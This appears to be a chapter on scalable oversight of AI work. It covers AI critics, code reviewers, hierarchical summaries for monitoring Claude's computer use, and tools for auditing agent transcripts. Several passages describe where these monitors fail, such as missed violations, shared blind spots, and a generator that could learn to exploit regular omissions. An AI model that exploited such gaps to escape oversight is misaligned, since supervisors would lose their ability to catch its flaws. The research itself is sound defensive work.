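The researchers also tested whether a model can explain all the flaws it detects. They had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One method used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The other used the model's critiques, with a person judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that it doesn't describe.

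For summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers than its critiques did, and the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues caution that part of the gap for summaries may arise because the model has learned that some writing styles go with careless work, which would help it guess that a summary is flawed without finding the flaw.

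A supervisor has reason to ask a critic for a score as well as a critique, because the critic may give a module a poor score without being able to describe what is wrong with it. An engineer can still spot-check that module.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs, 2024

The second study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), moved from summaries to computer code and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. To make the bugs harder to find, they also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code on whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included trivial complaints or invented bugs.

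Inserting bugs seems to have been essential. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. But inserted bugs differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. Before the researchers added a search step, CriticGPT had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

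The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's work. In a third arrangement, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments.

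| Reviewer | Serious problems missed | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Most | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Fewer | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as few as CriticGPT alone | Between the other two |

The contractors mainly helped by removing bad comments, which they did far more often than they added new ones. This fits the earlier point that people are better at confirming flaws than at finding them.

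A long critique is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

Score = R + λ × (number of passages flagged)

Here R is the reward model's rating and λ sets how much to favour longer critiques. Suppose one critique flags two passages and is rated 1.0, while another flags five and is rated 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the longer one scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. A supervisor can therefore choose between more misses and more false alarms without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

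"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second person checked "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6% of cases. This comparison mixes two effects, because the critic both selected the answers to recheck and showed people where to look.

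Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct and could not run the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They suspect that this imbalance caused the failure. If so, a supervisor who picks the most convincing of many candidate designs may also need to give the critic more computation.

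Answers in the main study's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, or roughly 40 lines of code, and the critic could not open other files. The study therefore didn't test for conflicts between modules.

### Teaching a critic to judge before it advises

Human ratings are expensive, and raters may not be able to judge critiques of very difficult work. For problems with known answers, developers can instead have one model, the actor, write a solution and revise it after the critic comments. They reward the critic if the revised solution is correct.

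*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this reward alone produces poor critics. The paper tested several versions on school mathematics problems. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct, or on how much it had improved, the critic became too cautious. It stopped the actor from spoiling correct answers but did little to help fix wrong ones.

Another version gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong. This critic became too aggressive. It helped the actor correct more wrong answers but also led it to change right ones, probably because each such mistake reduced the reward by only 0.2. In every version, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. The researchers attribute this to the rewards,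 which depend only on the actor's answers and so don't directly teach the critic to tell right from wrong.

They therefore divided the training into two stages:

- In the first stage, the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. What the actor does afterwards has no effect.
- In the second stage, the critic earns 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its own verdict was correct. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the critic that the first stage produced.

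For example, in the second stage, a critic that correctly calls an answer wrong earns 1.2 before the penalty if the actor then fixes the answer, and 0.2 if the actor fails. The next table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the MATH collection of competition problems.

| Training of the critic | Final answers correct | Critic's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | |
| Imitation of example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
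| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, but no reward for verdicts and no penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The actor got only 36.9% of the problems right at first, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been correct 63.1% of the time. The critic trained by imitation did only slightly better, yet it still improved the final answers. A supervisor needs reliable verdicts to decide whether to accept a design, and she can't assume a critic gives them just because its advice helps a generator.

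Skipping the first stage lowered the accuracy of final answers by one percentage point on MATH and just under three on another set of problems. Keeping both stages but removing the second stage's reward for verdicts and its penalty lowered accuracy slightly more, by 1.3 and 3.2 points. Xi and colleagues needed an answer key, but not a stronger model to write the critiques. The theatre program has no answer key. Its developers could use a test suite instead, but the critic would then learn to ignore whatever the tests don't cover.

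### Weak critics of strong models

Supervisors may eventually have to judge work from generators that are more capable than any critic they trust. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small-scale version of this problem in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The weaker model could help without solving the problem itself, for instance by pointing out that the answer had overlooked a condition.

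The researchers used graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), tests of following instructions (IFEval), and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond and IFEval, a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticized one with 14 billion. On AIME, the critic solved 40% of the problems itself, compared with 72% for the model it criticized. The first two columns of results are for a single attempt. For the other two, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

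| Test | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, weak critic | 16 attempts, no critic | 16 attempts, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Mathematics competition | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The single-attempt results matter most to a supervisor who receives one answer. In those results, the weak critic helped a great deal with following instructions but very little with science, and the gain in mathematics was two problems out of 60. Results for 16 attempts are less useful to her because she would still have to find the correct answer among them. They can also make variety look like skill, since 16 random guesses on a question with four options would include the right one 99% of the time.

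Some of the benefit may come from giving the strong model a second try. To test the effect of bad advice, the researchers took critiques that had turned a correct answer into an incorrect one and reused them on other attempts. With these critiques, the strong model still solved 88.0% of the instruction tests in 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% without revising. On the science questions, however, bad critiques removed the whole benefit and lowered the result to 83.3%. The study did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, so it does not show how much the critic itself contributed.

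Jin and colleagues then used the weak critiques to train the strong model, so that it would give better answers without a critic. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on the instruction tests and from 38.2% to 42.7% on a set of 121 science questions. These are the best results at any point in training, and by the last round, accuracy on the science questions had fallen to 39.3%. The training kept only critiques that led to correct revised answers, so somebody had to know which answers were correct. The method therefore doesn't yet solve how to supervise work that nobody can check.

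### Automated code review in use

Software companies now use critics like these every day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. By October 2025, it was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 external ones a day. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a short piece of code at a time, the newer reviewer can open the rest of the repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped a model find more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

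When the reviewer comments on code at OpenAI, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. The rate is 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on machine-written code. The lower rate could mean that its comments on Codex's work are less accurate, or that authors pay less attention to them. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known problems fell more for machine-written code than for human-written code.

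Other companies measure success differently:

| Reviewer | What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comments resolved (estimate) | About 40% |
| A reviewer at Beko, an appliance maker | Comments resolved | 73.8% |
| iCodeReviewer, for security problems | Comments accepted on one production line in one week | 84% for C and C++, 71% for Java |

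The Google figure comes from *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) and the last row from *iCodeReviewer* (2025). The rates aren't comparable, because the companies counted different things and their reviewers looked for different problems. The rates are also only proxies for accuracy, because developers can change code in response to a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. None of them measures how many flaws the reviewer missed.

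Even a resolved comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the flaw. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity, although quantities must be positive. Somebody reformats the line, and the comment becomes "outdated" while the fault remains. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next change fixes the fault completely, but then someone edits another function and the program accepts zero again.

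In an experiment with small artificial Python programs, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the flaw was still present. Alenezi proposes keeping a test for each comment and rerunning it whenever the code it depends on changes. With three tests per comment, this method caught 80.4% of the flaws that came back after a repair, while a rule that stopped checking after the first successful test caught none. The experiment doesn't show how often these errors happen in real projects.

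The same problem could affect the hospital director. She accepted the second version of the theatre program partly because the critic didn't repeat its point about the anaesthetist, but the critic could have missed the flaw the second time. A test that cancels an operation and checks whether the anaesthetist is free would be better evidence.

### Why precision can matter more than recall

A critic's recall is the share of real flaws that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. Without tuning, ChatGPT raised many issues that the human reviewers had not, but only about 40% of these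 were meaningful.

Suppose that 10 of the theatre program's 1,000 modules are flawed. A sensitive critic finds 9 of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the 990 sound modules, or about 49. The engineers receive about 58 reports, of which 9 are real, so the critic's recall is 90% but its precision is only about 15%. A more selective critic finds 7 of the flaws and raises false alarms on 0.5% of sound modules. If each report takes half an hour to check, the two compare as follows:

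| | Sensitive critic | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 58 | About 12 |
| Real flaws among them | 9 | 7 |
| Precision | 15% | 59% |
| Time to check every report | 29 hours | 6 hours |
| Flaws confirmed in the first 10 hours, on average | 3 | 7 |

If the engineers have only ten hours, they will find more flaws with the less sensitive critic. If they have thirty, the more sensitive critic is better, provided that the two extra flaws it finds are worth another 23 hours of work. At $100 an hour, each extra flaw costs about $1,160 to find, which is worth paying if the flaw could leave an operation without an anaesthetist but not if it only misaligns a heading.

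The sensitive critic also does better if it can rank its reports so that engineers first check the ones most likely to be right. McAleese and colleagues found that when people started with the critiques their reward model rated highest, they were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

OpenAI's researchers use a formula to decide whether a report is worth showing:

Net benefit = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

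Suppose a correct report saves five hours of work, checking a report takes half an hour, and a false alarm does additional harm, such as lost trust, equal to another half hour. A report is then worth showing only if it has more than about an 18% chance (1/5.5) of being correct. The sensitive critic's average report falls just short of this, while the selective critic's is well above it. If a correct report would save 100 hours, the threshold drops to about 1%, and both critics are worth using.

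More false alarms are acceptable when no person has to read the reports. OpenAI uses more sensitive checks while it trains its code generators, because false alarms there don't take up an engineer's time. It separately trains the reviewer whose reports people read.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If p is the share of modules that are flawed, r is the recall and f is the rate of false alarms on sound modules, then

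Precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If a critic catches 90% of flawed modules and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, its precision (the share of flagged modules that are flawed) is 67% when one module in ten is flawed, 15% when one in 100 is, and less than 2% when one in 1,000 is. A critic that works well on a poor generator's designs may therefore raise mostly false alarms as the generator improves. To keep its precision at 15% when one module in 1,000 is flawed, the critic would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound modules.

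## Summaries built from summaries

The two-page summary explains to the hospital director how the theatre program assigns rooms and what it does in an emergency, which a list of flaws doesn't do. The critic that wrote the summary couldn't read the program's ten million tokens at once, so it summarized the program in parts and then summarized those summaries.

### The algorithm

Recursive summarization, also called hierarchical merging, works as follows:

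1. Split the text into pieces that the model can read, preferably at natural boundaries such as the end of a chapter or module.
2. Summarize each piece.
3. Join the summaries in order.
4. If the result is still too long for the reader, treat it as the new text and start again.

Each round adds a level. If every summary is shorter than its input by a factor of c, reducing N tokens to n takes

L = log(N/n) / log(c)

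levels, rounded up. With c = 10, the theatre program shrinks from ten million tokens to a million, then 100,000, 10,000 and finally 1,000, which is about two pages. If each of the 1,000 modules is one piece, the critic writes 1,000 summaries at the first level, then 100, 10 and 1.

Each of these 1,111 summaries has an input of at most 10,000 tokens. An engineer can check any of them by reading a single module or ten short summaries, and developers can train the model on steps of that size. If the director doubts a sentence in the final summary, an engineer can trace it to one of the ten summaries below, and from there down to the code.

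But if the summary of one module misstates what the module does, every summary built from it can repeat the mistake and still match its input.

In incremental updating, an alternative to merging, the model reads the pieces in order and revises one running summary after each. *BooookScore* (2023) compared the two strategies on books and found that merging produced more coherent summaries, even though the model summarizes each piece without the full context. Incremental updating kept more detail.

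### Training on books, 2021

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used the algorithm to train a version of GPT-3 to summarize novels. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano managed the team at OpenAI. The project put the idea behind recursive reward modeling into practice, since the model's summaries of small parts helped people judge its summaries of larger ones.

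GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the researchers' software cut an average book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each piece, then summarized the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and usually needed two more levels to reach a summary of the whole book. At each step it also received earlier summaries from the same level as context for what had happened so far.

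People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. For each comparison, people looked only at the step's direct input, which might be a passage of the book or a group of summaries. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as a single step. In the time needed for 100,000 single-step examples and comparisons, people could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

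To test the model, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like a list of events.

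Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any individual step, because the final summary contained errors from every level. Some errors came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes made up of many small hints, such as growing resentment, where no single hint is important enough to appear in its chapter's summary.

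A program can have the same problem. If 200 modules each wait half a second for the same database, the summary of each module could reasonably leave that out, and the final summary would not mention that the program is slow.

### What longer context windows changed

A model with a million-token window can read almost any novel in one pass, so summarizing one no longer requires intermediate summaries. The theatre program still requires them, but in fewer levels. If the model reads 100,000 tokens at a time and writes 1,000, c is 100, and two levels are enough instead of four.

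Longer passes do not necessarily give more accurate summaries, since models also lose accuracy on long inputs. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compared two methods using Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with a 128,000-token window. In one, the model read as much of each document as fitted in a single pass. In the other, it merged summaries of 8,000-token pieces. The researchers divided the summaries of one novel into separate claims and checked each against the book. They found 60.0% of the claims correct with a single pass and 59.1% with merging.

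The share of correct claims in merged summaries rose to 72.7% when the model received important sentences from the book alongside the summaries it was merging. The model could compare the summaries with the original wording and catch a mistake before it passed to the next level. However, the improvement may be as small as three claims, because the percentages before and after are consistent with as few as 22 claims per summary. When the model received the sentences instead of the summaries, only 48.8% of its claims were correct.

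Newer models may do better in a single pass, but famous books are a poor test of this. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) had models summarize 25 well-known books, either from the full text or from memory. Other models usually judged the summaries made from the text to be better, but for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, they often judged those from memory to be better. A model that summarizes a famous book well may therefore be drawing on what people have written about it, which it can't do for a newly generated program.

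### Anthropic's monitoring system

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by moving the pointer, clicking and typing. The company wanted to detect abuse, but a single request may reveal very little. A user who asks Claude to click a button could be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. Monitoring systems commonly use classifiers that score each interaction for harmfulness, but a score doesn't preserve the details that would link one click to thousands of others. Classifiers also mainly detect the kinds of harm their developers expected.

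Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the system that Anthropic added to its classifiers. It has two levels:

- An interaction summary covers one request and Claude's response, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model reduces them to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and facts such as the languages used.
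- A usage summary combines hundreds of interaction summaries, typically all from one user. It describes the different kinds of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions that a reviewer can open.

For example, 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Summarizing each interaction in 300 tokens reduces the total to 90,000, which fits in one context window.

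The instructions define levels of harm and give examples, and the model assigns each summary to a level. Staff then review the accounts that seem most harmful. The model is also instructed to flag anything clearly harmful that the examples don't cover. This is how the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not among the examples. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour it had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

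Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and rated them on a four-point scale. They rated 96% at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete. "Mostly" allows for minor faults, and staff were judging whether a summary was good enough for assessing harm, so the figures may not apply to other decisions. If the sample was typical, about 12 of the 300 interaction summaries behind a usage summary would have serious inaccuracies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, and several generations of newer models have since replaced it.

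Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences about patterns. A rater can check an interaction summary against a single interaction. But a usage summary's statement that "this account is a click farm" depends on hundreds of interactions, none of which has to show this on its own. The rater would need to read them all and then decide whether the inference was reasonable, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

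The team therefore checked usage summaries while using them. A reviewer read the summary and, if it seemed to show a violation, opened the cited requests and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations itself. The researchers compared the system's harm ratings with the reviewers' conclusions and adjusted the instructions to improve the ratings. They call usage summaries "highly reliable" indicators but give no figure. The procedure also reveals more about false alarms than about missed violations, since reviewers had little reason to open the records of an account whose summary looked harmless.

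### Condensing an agent's transcript

An AI agent working on a long task leaves a transcript of its messages, its actions and their results. The UK's AI Security Institute has analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent tests. Each is dozens of pages long, so at thirty pages each, they would total almost 192,000 pages.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that the institute developed with Meridian Labs. The tool numbers each of the agent's outputs in order, and the user supplies a fixed list of activities, such as "running experiments" or "writing the paper". One or more language models then divide the transcript into phases and label each phase from the list. Ordinary software adds recorded facts, such as how many tokens each phase used. The resulting report shows all of this on one timeline, where a reader can go from any label to the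 part of the transcript it describes.

The researchers demonstrated Transect on an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that had to write a machine learning paper. The agent generated about 13 million tokens and delegated work to other agents 79 times. The timeline showed mostly practical work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. A reviewer who read only the finished paper might have missed this.

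The demonstration doesn't establish how often the labels are right. Transect can query one model several times, or query several models, and report how often the answers agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the models may agree because they make the same mistake, and that only a comparison with a trusted answer, usually an expert's, could show whether a label is correct. Labels for delegated work, which produced 89% of the tokens, are at particular risk of being wrong because Transect classifies each helper agent by the instructions it received, and the agent may have done something else.

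In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly test a related tool of their own, EBG. A program with fixed rules groups the original pieces of evidence without rewriting them. For instance, it places a user's request beside the agent's action and its reply. It also links related groups. A language model reads the result and reports decisions that a person should verify.

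In one part of the evaluation, the researchers changed five behaviours in a program without making any of its existing tests fail. One such change could make a scoring rule accept similar answers instead of requiring an exact match. In another part, models read records of real programming sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, and had to identify the decision that caused the objection.

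Eight models took each part of the test with the original material and with EBG. They scored better with EBG in 67 of 72 comparisons across nine measures. But no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure for the real sessions, so a supervisor who relied on these reports would have missed many of the decisions that users objected to.

### What three levels lose

Suppose each level keeps a decisive detail with probability 0.95, whatever happened at the other levels. Three levels then keep it with probability

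0.95³ = 0.857

so about one decisive detail in seven never reaches the supervisor. With four levels the probability is 0.815. To keep 95% of such details through three levels, each level would have to keep about 98.3%.

Decisions often depend on more than one detail, and if a decision depends on ten, all ten survive three levels of summary only 21% of the time. A conflict between two modules is visible in the summary only if the relevant detail from each module survives. For the theatre modules, where one uses local time and the other uses universal time, the probability is 0.857², or about 0.735. The true probability is probably lower, because neither module's time format looks important by itself.

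The losses at different levels may not be independent. A detail that survives one level is often prominent, which also helps it survive the next. If each level would keep 95% of the details, three levels together keep between 85% (when each would drop a different 5%) and 95% (when all would drop the same 5%).

The share of details kept may also fall from one level to the next, which can cause greater losses. A detail that gets a full sentence at the first level may shrink to a vague phrase at the second, which makes the model more likely to drop it at the third. If the three levels keep 95%, 90% and 80% of the details they receive, about 68% of the original details survive.

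Dependence also affects whether a second attempt helps. If losses are random and the supervisor repeats the whole procedure with the text split in different places, both attempts will lose the same detail only about 2% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries changed their summaries significantly. But if the model drops a detail because it treats all such details as unimportant, it will probably drop it again, and a generator could learn to exploit such a regular omission.

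An experiment with people found that intermediate summaries can make the final summary either better or worse. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) gave crowd workers 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long. In a chain, one worker shortened the abstract to 1,000 characters, the next shortened that summary to 500, and so on down to 64. Other workers shortened the abstract directly to each length. Since the final lengths were the same, any difference between the chained and direct summaries had to come from the intermediate summaries.

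The further along a chain a summary was, the more likely the next summary was to keep its important phrases, but the less likely it was to keep its facts. For example, the word "coffee" could remain while the finding about coffee was lost or reversed. Chained summaries represented the papers' conclusions correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did.

The quality of early summaries also affected later ones. Workers who started from the best of the previous summaries preserved many kinds of fact at least as well as workers who read the abstract itself, but they preserved the conclusion less well. Poor early summaries made later ones worse. Details in the same chain therefore tend to survive or disappear together.

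Language models also accumulate errors when they process their own output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly had models translate a text back and forth between languages. Longer and more complex chains often distorted the text more. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the distortion but did not prevent it.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

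A faithful summary adds nothing false and omits nothing that the decision depends on. A person can look for false additions by dividing the summary into single claims and checking each against the source, as Ou and Lapata did. This is expensive for long texts. They cite an earlier study in which checking took ten hours per book, not counting the time to read it, and cost $200 to $250 per book.

They also used three automatic measures. SummaC and AlignScore estimate how consistent a summary is with the source text. PRISMA compares the model's summary with an expert's. Its score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports and R is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary contains. The score is low if either share is low, so PRISMA also penalizes omissions.

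Which method is best depends on the measure. The second column of the table comes from checking a single novel by hand, and the other columns are averages over 194 books.

| How the model made the summary | Claims correct | SummaC | AlignScore | PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, with source sentences added | 72.7% | 37.6 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Single pass | 60.0% | 38.4 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Merging | 59.1% | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
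| Merging source sentences instead of summaries | 48.8% | 41.6 | 59.7 | 23.5 |

SummaC ranks the four methods in the reverse order of the manual check. One book is too little evidence to settle which ranking is right, but a summary can score well on consistency with the source by staying close to the source's wording, even if it covers minor scenes and omits the plot. PRISMA matches the manual check on the best and worst methods, but it needs an expert's summary, which doesn't exist for a program no expert has read.

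Questions can test for omissions more directly. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about the books from their summaries alone. The model did better with the longer summaries one level below the top than with the final ones. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) also uses questions to evaluate book summaries. The hospital director could list the questions her decision depends on, such as what happens to the schedule during a power cut, and have someone try to answer them from the two pages. If they can't answer a question, the summary has a gap, but even a confident answer may be wrong.

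Studies have found many unsupported statements in summaries of long texts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports faithfulness scores from 0.151 to 0.674 for sentences in book summaries, much lower than for short texts. Sentences unrelated to the book's key facts were especially unreliable. The study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

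### Conclusions that become too broad

Summaries of short texts can also mislead without inventing anything. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

- A statement about the people in a study becomes one about people in general.
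- A result in the past tense moves into the present, so that "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- A description becomes advice.

One article reported that dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn how long the study lasted or which doses it tested.

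DeepSeek's summaries contained broad conclusions more often than the original abstracts did, by 26 to 67 percentage points depending on the instructions. The gap was 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o, 56 to 73 for Llama 3.3 70B and −1 to 20 for Claude models. Three of the models also summarized 100 medical articles for which experts had written summaries, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

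Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard, counting a change of tense alone as an overgeneralization. They tested whether the summaries kept to what the originals claimed, not whether the broader statements were true, and some of them may be. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

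The same kind of change could mislead the hospital director. If a module's documentation says that emergency rescheduling works for up to 40 operations a day, but the final summary leaves out that limit, she may accept a program that fails at her largest hospital.

Engineers can measure how often this happens with their own summarizer by planting known restrictions, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs. In each trial, they add one restriction to one module, run the summarizer and check whether the restriction reaches the final two pages. If the critic summarizes each piece independently, only the four summaries above that module need to be redone, so 100 trials require 400 new summaries instead of 111,100. If 86 of the 100 restrictions survive, the true survival rate for restrictions of that kind is probably between 78% and 91%.

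## Combining the assessments and inspecting the details

The hospital director now has to make one decision based on a cost estimate, a constraint check, a list of flaws and a two-page summary. A failed constraint check can be enough to reject the program. More often she has to weigh trade-offs, such as a lower running cost against slower rescheduling in an emergency. When she doubts an assessment, she also has to choose which part of the program her engineers should inspect.

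### Comparing two transit systems

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe how a person could compare two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitated people's judgments of such designs would copy their mistakes, and learning from real results would take ten years per example. The researchers suggest dividing the comparison into smaller questions, having copies of an AI system answer them, and letting a person combine the answers. In their training method, iterated amplification, the system learns to give the combined answer on its own. A person working with copies of the improved system can then answer slightly harder questions.

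The three main questions are which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The researchers split usefulness and cost twice more, which gives 17 detailed questions, and leave the search for risks undivided. They point out that combining the answers requires value judgments. Some of the detailed questions do too:

| Part of the comparison | Estimates | Value judgments |
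|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Number of passengers, capacity at bottlenecks, speed, waiting times, delays | Which routes and groups of passengers matter most |
| Cost | Construction, maintenance, interest on debt, what the money could earn elsewhere | How much costs in the distant future count, and how bad it is to spoil a view or close a street |
| Risks | What could go wrong, and how likely it is | Which risks the city is willing to take |
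| Overall comparison | | How much cost and risk a given gain in usefulness is worth |

A value judgment can reverse the result even when nobody disputes the estimates. Suppose a metro costs $2 billion to build and $50 million a year to maintain for 30 years, while a bus network costs $1.4 billion to build and $90 million a year to maintain. To add up costs from different years, planners choose a discount rate, r, which makes later costs count for less:

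Total cost = construction + yearly maintenance × (1 − (1 + r)⁻³⁰)/r

At a discount rate of 3%, the metro costs $2.98 billion and the buses cost $3.16 billion. At 7%, the metro costs $2.62 billion and the buses $2.52 billion. Above about 5.2%, the buses are cheaper. Interest rates help planners choose the discount rate, but the choice also depends on how much the city cares about the people who will be its taxpayers in thirty years.

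The same can happen with usefulness. If the metro saves 60,000 commuters ten minutes a day and the buses save 20,000 people without cars 25 minutes a day, the metro saves more time in total, 600,000 minutes against 500,000. But the buses are more useful if a minute matters more than 1.2 times as much to someone without a car as to a metro commuter.

If a critic returns only "the metro is better", the supervisor can't see these choices. Giving her the estimates and the points at which the answer changes, such as the 5.2% discount rate, would be more helpful. Christiano and colleagues hope that the AI system will learn people's value judgments as it becomes more skilled and eventually help combine the answers. The supervisor would then have to check whether the system's priorities match her own.

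Separate answers can also rest on different assumptions. If one critic estimates waiting times for a train every three minutes and another estimates maintenance for a train every six minutes, both may be right, but their estimates can't be combined because they describe different timetables. The supervisor can reduce this problem by giving every critic the same written assumptions.

### Aspects that nobody assessed

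Leike and colleagues require the questions to cover every aspect of the design. None of the 17 transit questions covers air pollution, though a critic searching for risks might mention it. This gap does little harm if experienced planners drew up both designs, since they probably considered pollution anyway. But a generator that has learned to reduce costs might choose old diesel buses.

Leike and colleagues suggest using a second agent to look for omissions, and improving the list after seeing how earlier designs turned out. For transit systems, waiting for those results would again take years.

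A supervisor can roughly estimate how many omissions remain unfound by having two critics search for them separately. If one critic finds eight, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, they have found ten in total. The second critic found half of the first critic's eight, so it probably found about half of all omissions. Since it found six, the total is probably about 12, with about two still unfound. The estimate will be too low if both critics tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they are copies of one model.

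### Whether errors accumulate

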